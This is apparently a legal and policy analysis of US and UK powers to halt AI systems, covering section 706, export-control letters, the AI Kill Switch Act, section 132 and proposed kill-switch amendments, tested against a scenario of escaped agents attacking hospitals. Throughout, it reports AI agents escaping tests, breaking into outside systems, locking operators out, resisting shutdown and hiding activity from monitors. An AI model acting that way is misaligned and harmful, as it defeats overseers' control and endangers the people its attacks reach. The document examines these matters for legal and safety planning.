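"Licensing" is a fair description of the pressure on companies that want to release a new model, but the term is less useful for judging whether the order was lawful. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the statute. That was a sensible argument because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual law for challenging federal agencies.

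### Export controls compared with section 706

Export controls were much easier to use than section 706 would have been. The Commerce Department sent one letter to one company and did not have to claim that there was a war. To get the same result with section 706, the President would have had to close the links of every data centre serving the models, which would also have cut off whatever else those buildings were running.

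But such a letter works only if the company can obey it, and in the test case the operator cannot. Another letter telling the operator to keep foreigners away from the agents would change nothing. Breaking into an American hospital is also not an export. The order would have to go to the carriers, and section 706 is the power that applies to them.

The June order also restricted who could access the models, not whether they could run. As Mayer Brown describes it, the letter would not have stopped Anthropic's American staff from running the models internally. That limit is reasonable if the government is worried about foreign spies, but it would be a serious gap if the danger came from the model itself, as it did in the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins.

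### Bills that would create a power to halt AI

The most developed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require large AI companies to keep a working way to shut down their systems. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, order a shutdown after a "covered incident".

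Covered incidents include an AI system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down, hiding what it is doing from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage that its operator did not intend. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The break-ins in Virginia would qualify without having to be classed as a war.

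The Secretary's order must be proportionate. It could suspend one account, end all access or shut the system down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and its activity data. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not pause the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with a few hundred thousand dollars at most in an ordinary case under section 706. The bill sets no expiry date for an order.

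Three gaps would limit the power:

- **Testing.** Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began in a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exception ended when the agents escaped. The phrase "other structured testing" has no definition and would give the company a good reply.
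- **New models.** The company must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this excludes a model in its first year on sale, when people know least about how it behaves. The Secretary could correct this by rule, because the bill requires the department to update its definitions every year.
- **Carriers and landlords.** The order goes to the company that operates the AI, not to the firms that run its cables or own its building.

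The last gap matters most in Virginia. The bill might have prevented the emergency by requiring the operator to maintain a better shutdown system. Once the existing system had failed, the Secretary could only order the operator to do what it was already trying to do.

| | Section 706(d) | June 2026 export-control letter | AI Kill Switch Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must come first | A proclaimed war or threat of war | A judgement that the technology might reach foreign military intelligence | A finding that a covered incident has occurred |
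| Who has to act | Owner of the wire facility, or officials | Company supplying the model | Company operating the model |
| What stops | Signals on the closed links | Foreign nationals' access; in practice, everyone's | Anything from one account to the whole system |
| Use in the Virginia case | Would cut the fibre, but the trigger is probably not met | None | Little, because the operator has lost control |

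Other bills would do less to halt a running system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would have required developers to build in a way for people to shut their systems down, but the Senate blocked it in September. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer, calls for national standards for tracking AI agents and revoking their access. That could help with the problem Hugging Face had in July, when it could see an attack but couldn't tell whose agents were responsible.

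Giella quotes Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates dismissing the discussion because AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". Gates is only partly right, because OpenAI's agents did take over a research cluster in July, though the company was able to shut them down. He prefers mandatory monitoring, which would have been more useful than a government halt order in most of the year's incidents. But that is a weak argument against preparing for a case like Virginia, since Congress would have no time to write a law once it had begun.

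None of these bills had become law by early December. Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) reports that in September senators from both parties expected no AI bill to move soon. Mark Warner, a Democrat, said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". The same month, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and cited his administration's action against Anthropic, according to Salina Post's *What President Trump says is enough to contain rogue AI* (2026).

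Lieu still wants his bill passed before this Congress ends in early January. It remains in the Homeland Security Committee, and if it doesn't pass by then, he would have to reintroduce it. He would be in a better position in the next Congress, because Democrats will control both chambers and elected him to their House leadership in November. Trump, who would have to sign the bill, said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost.

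## Whether section 132 could do it, and Parliament's AI shutdown proposals of 2026

In the test case, a British minister could establish grounds for acting in London much more easily than the President could in Virginia. Agents breaking into hospital systems threaten public safety and public health, and section 132 allows a minister to act on such threats if he or she reasonably believes that a direction is necessary. The operator's admission that it has lost control is better evidence than ministers usually have in an emergency.

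Necessity should not be hard to show either, because the carriers will not act without a legal order. A direction that named only the links to one building would be much easier to defend in court than one that closed a carrier's whole network, which would be difficult to justify because it could also cut off hospitals.

The main doubt is who should receive the order. Section 132 applies to anyone who provides an electronic communications network or service, or who makes associated facilities available. The carriers, the building's owner and the AI company fit that description to very different degrees.

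### Who would have to obey in London

The carriers clearly qualify, because conveying signals is their business. The same power covers fibre and satellite links, so the minister would avoid the American problem of being able to close only the backup. However, officials would have to find every carrier for this route to work.

The owner of the building may be a better target. In the connection room, the owner often supplies the short cables, known as cross-connects, that join the carriers' cables to the tenants'. These carry signals, and it probably doesn't matter that plain fibre has no electronics, because a network can include elements that are "not active". If that is right, the owner provides a small network, and Ofcom could suspend the owner's entitlement to provide the AI operator's cross-connects. One order would then cut all the operator's fibre links through the room, whichever carriers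 supply them, and leave the other tenants connected. Officials would still have to check for cables that bypass the room and deal with the dish on the roof.

A minister might go further and claim that the entire data centre is an associated facility. The wording gives this some support, because an associated facility can support other services that run over a network, as an online AI service does.

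But the same reasoning would cover a bank's computer room and a newspaper's web server, since online banking and news sites also run over the internet. The Act's official notes illustrate the phrase with pay television, so a judge would probably hesitate to read it as granting power over most of the digital economy. The broad reading is arguable, but a minister would be unwise to rely on it when an order to the carriers would have the same effect.

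The AI company is the least obvious recipient. Its AI service is not a communications service, because a company whose model writes text or code supplies material and does not mainly convey signals. The company may still be a provider because of the links between its processors. Large models run across many processors at once, which constantly exchange data over fast links inside the building. The Act counts signals that pass between machines, and a provider does not have to serve the public. Whoever runs those links therefore seems to be providing a private network, and Ofcom could suspend their entitlement to do so.

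This is the only way section 132 might stop computation as well as traffic, because a model spread across many servers cannot run if they lose contact with each other. A smaller model that fits on one server would keep running. The argument follows the words of the Act, but no minister, regulator or court is known to have adopted it, and a judge might see it as stretching a power over communications to do something else. Using section 132 this way would also add little in the test case. The operator has lost remote control, so someone would have to go in and unplug the internal network by hand, and they could just as easily turn off the servers.

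Otherwise, section 132 only allows disconnection. Even if the whole data centre were an associated facility, Ofcom could only suspend the owner's entitlement to make it available for use with a network, and the owner could comply by disconnecting the building from the network. That is enough for London, where the operator wants the agents stopped and will send people into the building. If the operator wanted to keep them running, officials would also need a power to enter the building, which emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act could provide.

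Sobel's complaint that there is "no big red button" to shut down a data centre is therefore correct for the machines but overstated for their connections.

### Sobel's new clause 12

Sobel tried to create the missing power by amending the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill. The government introduced the bill in November 2025 to update the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which set security rules for organisations such as hospitals and energy companies. The bill extends these rules to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT.

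He drew up the amendment with ControlAI, a group that campaigns against developing superintelligent AI. Eleven other MPs sponsored it: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would have allowed regulations giving a Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres or the AI systems they use or deploy.

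The minister could use the powers only in an "AI security or operational emergency". This means having reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Something has compromised the security or operation of at least one important network or information system.
- The use or operation of an AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not the AI was acting autonomously.
- The compromise poses a "catastrophic risk".

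A catastrophic risk is one with a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to the country's security, defence or intelligence capabilities, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Agents disabling hospitals across London would meet this test, but agents that had got into one hospital's appointment system probably would not. Section 132 might already apply in the second case.

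| | Section 132 | New clause 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any threat to public safety or health, or a national security need | A compromise that AI helped to cause and that poses a catastrophic risk |
| Proof | Reasonable grounds for believing that a direction is necessary | Reasonable grounds for believing that there is an AI emergency |
| Object | Providers of communications networks, services and associated facilities | Data centres, or AI systems that they use or deploy |
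| Speed | Takes effect when Ofcom notifies the provider | The minister orders the shutdown over a secure channel, once regulations exist |
| Oversight | Provider can comment afterwards or appeal; no report to Parliament | Report to Parliament within seven days, followed by a debate; High Court review of enforcement action |

Section 132 is stricter than new clause 12 in one way that the proof row does not show. It requires the minister to believe that the shutdown itself is necessary. New clause 12 would require only that there is an emergency, and it does not say that the response must be necessary or proportionate. Ministers could have added such a test in the regulations, and the Human Rights Act would often have supplied one, but it is odd to leave the test out of a power to close a data centre.

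The speed row also needs a caveat, because the amendment would not have given anyone a power on the day the bill became law. It provides that regulations "may" confer one, so ministers would first have had to write those regulations, and could have chosen never to.

### Preparing for a shutdown

The best part of the amendment covers preparation for an emergency. The regulations would have had to make data centre operators install the equipment needed for a shutdown, give ministers a secure way to contact them, and hold regular exercises. The exercises would probably have revealed which cables serve a building and who can unplug them. After a shutdown, an operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting. Section 132 has no similar requirements.

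Shutdown equipment is also a security risk. Anyone who broke into the minister's secure channel could use it to turn off British data centres. This is a reason to require a person at the site to confirm each order, even though that would cause some delay.

The enforcement provisions are less well drafted. An operator would commit an offence by breaking the rules on preparation, but the text does not expressly make it an offence to refuse a shutdown order. The powers to close premises and turn systems off also depend on the preparation offence. A well-prepared operator who refused a shutdown order might therefore have escaped both prosecution and the use of those powers, unless the regulations added a duty to comply.

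The safeguards involving the High Court have a similar gap, because they would apply only to enforcement. If officials used the enforcement powers, the minister would have to give written reasons and tell the company that it could go to the court. The court could then confirm, change or cancel the requirements and order compensation, which is more than section 132 offers. A company that obeyed the original order at once would have to seek an ordinary judicial review instead.

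More seriously, the amendment might not have covered the kind of AI that caused the year's worst incident. It counts an AI system as "used or deployed" only if someone has made it available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to organisations that run essential services. OpenAI's agents were running partly on an unreleased research model when they broke into Hugging Face. If the London agents ran on a model that only its developer used, the minister would have had no power to shut down the model or the data centre.

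The amendment would have required ministers to report to Parliament every six months on the causes of AI emergencies. It lists AI that can escape human oversight, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'", among the subjects to consider. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* claims that the text defines superintelligence and that this could be the first such definition in law, but the text names it as a subject for the reports and does not really define it.

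### The Commons debate of 16 June

Two weeks earlier, in the debate on national emergencies, Sobel had named two types of emergency that need agility and long-term planning, according to Parallel Parliament: climate and nature, and AI and data centres. He bases his case for the amendment on the scale of the possible harm, and ControlAI quotes him telling The Telegraph that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". He also argued in an article for ControlAI that Britain is not sovereign without an AI kill switch.

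MPs debated new clause 12 on 16 June, along with many other changes to the bill. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records Sobel pointing out that Greater London is Europe's largest data centre market, and that having data centres in Britain allows the government to regulate them. This is the strongest practical point in favour of his proposal, because a British minister can give orders about a data centre near London but cannot order a company in Virginia to turn off its servers.

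Other MPs were more worried about shutdowns controlled from abroad. Several warned that someone abroad might be able to disable imported Chinese equipment, and one cited hundreds of buses that Norway and Denmark had bought from China. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, referred to the American order that had just cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. She was concerned that a decision in another country could interrupt British public services, which a power to close British data centres would not prevent.

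The House voted on three proposals that day and rejected all of them, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*:

- a strategy for reducing reliance on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77;
- a register of states that threaten British cyber security, by 258 to 151;
- a ban on sharing certain information with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial, by 246 to 162.

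New clause 12 was not among them, so MPs never voted on whether ministers should be able to shut down AI, and the bill went to the House of Lords without that power. In July the minister Kanishka Narayan wrote to MPs to answer questions left over from the debate. The summary of his letter in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists food supply, internet-connected devices and the bill's protections, but does not mention a shutdown power.

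### Lord Clement-Jones's version

The proposal had better timing in the Lords, where peers examined the bill in detail after most of the year's AI break-ins had become public. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, reported on 3 September that supporters were calling the power a "vital safety net".

Lord Clement-Jones proposed the new version with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding, who ran the telecoms company TalkTalk when hackers stole its customers' data in 2015. The text, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), kept Sobel's three-part definition almost unchanged but would have extended the duties to "AI providers", meaning those who deploy AI systems on a substantial scale. It also added penalties of up to two years in prison for operators and providers who broke the rules on preparation.

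The peers partly closed the gap over unreleased models. Their definition of an emergency could apply to any AI operating from a data centre, even if nobody outside the company could use it. But the power to shut down an individual AI system still covered only systems deployed on a substantial scale. If a research model escaped in London, the minister could have closed the whole data centre but could not have ordered the shutdown of the model alone. This is backwards, because closing the data centre would do far more harm to its other tenants.

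The peers also introduced a numbering mistake when they inserted a subsection on penalties without updating the later references. As a result, the duty to give reasons and explain the right to go to court refers to the penalties instead of the enforcement powers. A government that supported the idea could easily have corrected this.

The amendment could not pass at this stage against the government's wishes, because peers considered the bill in Grand Committee, where there are no votes and an amendment fails if anyone objects. The committee sat on 1 and 3 September and had moved past this part of the bill by 4 September. There is no sign that the Lords added the power later.

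Peers also proposed two slower ways of controlling dangerous AI. Clement-Jones wanted the AI Security Institute to be able to set safety standards for the most advanced systems, inspect them, and have them suspended or restricted if they fell short. Ministers would have had to provide for notice and appeals, so withdrawing an unsafe product would have taken days or weeks, and the power would have been little use while agents were attacking hospitals.

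Kidron went further, with a list of "red lines". Companies would have had to show that certain AI products could not evade shutdown, copy themselves or carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, and the institute would have had to approve the products before anyone in Britain could use them. Proving that a model cannot do something is very difficult, because testers can never be sure that they have not missed an ability. Her proposal would probably have kept many advanced models off the British market.

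### The government's objection

The government rejected the shutdown power on Friday 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* for the Press Association. According to a BBC report summarised in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the reasoning was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available, or if someone developed it, elsewhere. TechRadar's headline warns more bluntly that Britain is "still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US", and the article, Hale's (2026) *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, also raises the question of whether a kill switch is possible.

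This is a good argument against banning a model in one country, but a poor one against stopping particular machines. The hospitals in the test case are under attack from agents in a known building near London, and those agents are no less dangerous because other copies exist abroad. Closing the London site would leave the Virginia agents running, but it would halve the number of attackers the hospitals face, and the American government could work on the rest.

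Supporters of the power are partly to blame for the misunderstanding. "Kill switch" suggests a way to turn off AI in general, but the amendments were about data centres and particular AI systems. A more modest name might have made the amendments harder to dismiss on the ground that AI exists in other countries.

A minister could also reply that existing law is enough. That is largely true of the connections, which section 132 covers, but not of the machines. Relying on existing law would also require officials to know how to use a power that no minister is known to have used. If the government takes this view, the obvious next step is to publish guidance on when and how it would direct Ofcom to disconnect a data centre.

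ITPro reports a different criticism, that a kill switch "only solves half the problem" while British firms depend on foreign technology. That is a fair reason to reduce this dependence as well as have a kill switch, but reducing it would take years and would not help a hospital during an attack.

Data centre companies would have good reason to object to the cost. They would have to pay for shutdown equipment and exercises, and one tenant's AI could lead to every tenant's machines being shut down. The amendments also provide no compensation unless a court orders it. A rule that ministers must try the narrowest effective step first would address much of this objection, but neither version contains one.

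The amendments also face a civil liberties objection. Their definition of an AI system is broad enough to include a spam filter, and the AI only has to have "contributed to" the emergency. A human hacker's use of an AI tool could therefore give ministers grounds to close a data centre that also hosts newspapers and campaign groups. The order would not need a judge's approval in advance and would have no expiry date. However, the catastrophic-risk test would rule out most misuse, and the minister would have to explain the decision to Parliament within a week. Section 132, which is already in force, has a lower threshold and no such duty, so the objection applies to it at least as strongly.

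### The government's clause on AI agents

The government tabled its own clause on AI on 19 October, five weeks after rejecting the kill switch, and the Lords agreed to it on 26 October. The clause deals with cases in which people lose oversight or control of an AI agent, as happened at OpenAI in July and in the test case.

The purpose is to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The clause allows for investigation and enforcement, but ministers will set out the detail in secondary legislation, made under powers in an Act, after consulting the industry.

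Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the clause gives ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products, wherever the companies are based. That would partly answer the government's objection that the most dangerous models may be abroad. But an American company that refused to cooperate would still be hard to inspect, particularly if the US government backed it.

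The government has not presented the clause as a shutdown power, and it would be surprising if it were one, so soon after ministers rejected the idea. Depending on the secondary legislation, enforcement could conceivably include an order to stop using an agent until its operator had fixed a fault. Even then, the order would come from an investigator after an incident, not from a minister during one. In London, the clause might help officials find out why the operator lost control, but they would still need section 132 to cut the links.

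Investigation could still be useful, because governments usually learned of the incidents of 2026 after they had ended. The bill's ordinary reporting rules may also help. Data centre operators and other regulated companies would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, as Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains. Both the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre would receive the notifications.

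A day is still a long time for agents that can finish a break-in within ten hours. It is also unclear how far the rules would apply to AI companies. Kidron and Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to find out whether the bill's term "relevant digital service" includes AI agents and large language models.

### National security directions

Part 4 of the bill comes closest to a shutdown power, though it does not mention AI. It lets ministers give binding directions to regulated organisations for national security reasons. From August the government proposed changes to expand it, which appear in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026).

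One group of changes would widen clause 43, the main power, by letting ministers give directions to organisations that the bill's ordinary rules do not cover. The organisation would have to do work that the minister considers essential to the economy or daily life, or supply something that such work depends on. An AI company whose software keeps hospitals running might qualify.

Ministers would first have to make regulations naming the organisation, or organisations of its kind. Both Houses normally have to approve such regulations in draft. In an urgent case, ministers could make them immediately, but they would lapse after 28 days, not counting longer breaks in Parliament's sittings, unless both Houses had approved them by then. A direction given in the meantime would remain valid.

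Another change would create "vendor-related" directions, for cases where using a supplier's products could endanger national security. A minister could order an organisation to stop using, remove or disable the products if this was necessary and proportionate. The supplier could be in any country, so ministers could order hospitals to stop using a particular company's AI agents even if the agents ran in Virginia. This partly answers the complaint that Britain cannot do anything about foreign AI.

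Neither kind of direction fits the London case well. A vendor-related direction is an order to a customer, and the hospitals are victims of the agents, not customers. The minister could use clause 43 to tell a hospital to disconnect itself, but that would also cut it off from patient records and test results. To give orders to the data centre's owner, the minister would have to show a risk involving systems that the owner uses or relies on. The owner could dispute that there was such a risk if the agents had taken over only a tenant's machines.

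The position might be different for the AI operator, because the government's definition of a compromise includes any unauthorised interference with a system, and the agents have locked the operator's own engineers out. If the operator did essential work or supplied those who did, a minister could probably order it to disable its servers. As with the American bill, the minister would be ordering a company to do what it was already trying to do. The power would be more useful against an operator that denied there was a problem.

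Clause 43 is also narrower than section 132 because it covers only risks to national security. A threat to public health would not be enough by itself, though a widespread attack on hospitals would almost certainly count as a risk to national security too.

The government also wanted the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister usually based in the Cabinet Office, to be able to give these directions. The Cabinet Office coordinates the government's response to crises, but the Chancellor cannot use section 132 because he or she is not a Secretary of State.

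The directions could be kept much more secret than one under section 132. For vendor-related directions, ministers could forbid the recipient to reveal that the direction exists, if they considered this necessary and proportionate for national security. They would normally have to publish a notice of each one and report the number to Parliament every year, but could omit from the notice anything that would harm national security. Clement-Jones wanted companies to be able to appeal against penalties to the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court that would decide for itself whether the penalty was right. The Lords Constitution Committee had recommended such an appeal.

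### Whether the bill is law

The bill had not become law by 5 December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November and made its own amendments, which the Lords will consider on 7 December. Both Houses must agree on every word before the bill can receive royal assent, the formal step that makes it an Act.

After royal assent, ministers would still have to write the secondary legislation on AI agents and name any additional organisations that could receive directions before they could use all of these powers. If the London attack began this week, the minister would have to rely on section 132 to disconnect the building and on the operator's staff to turn off the machines.
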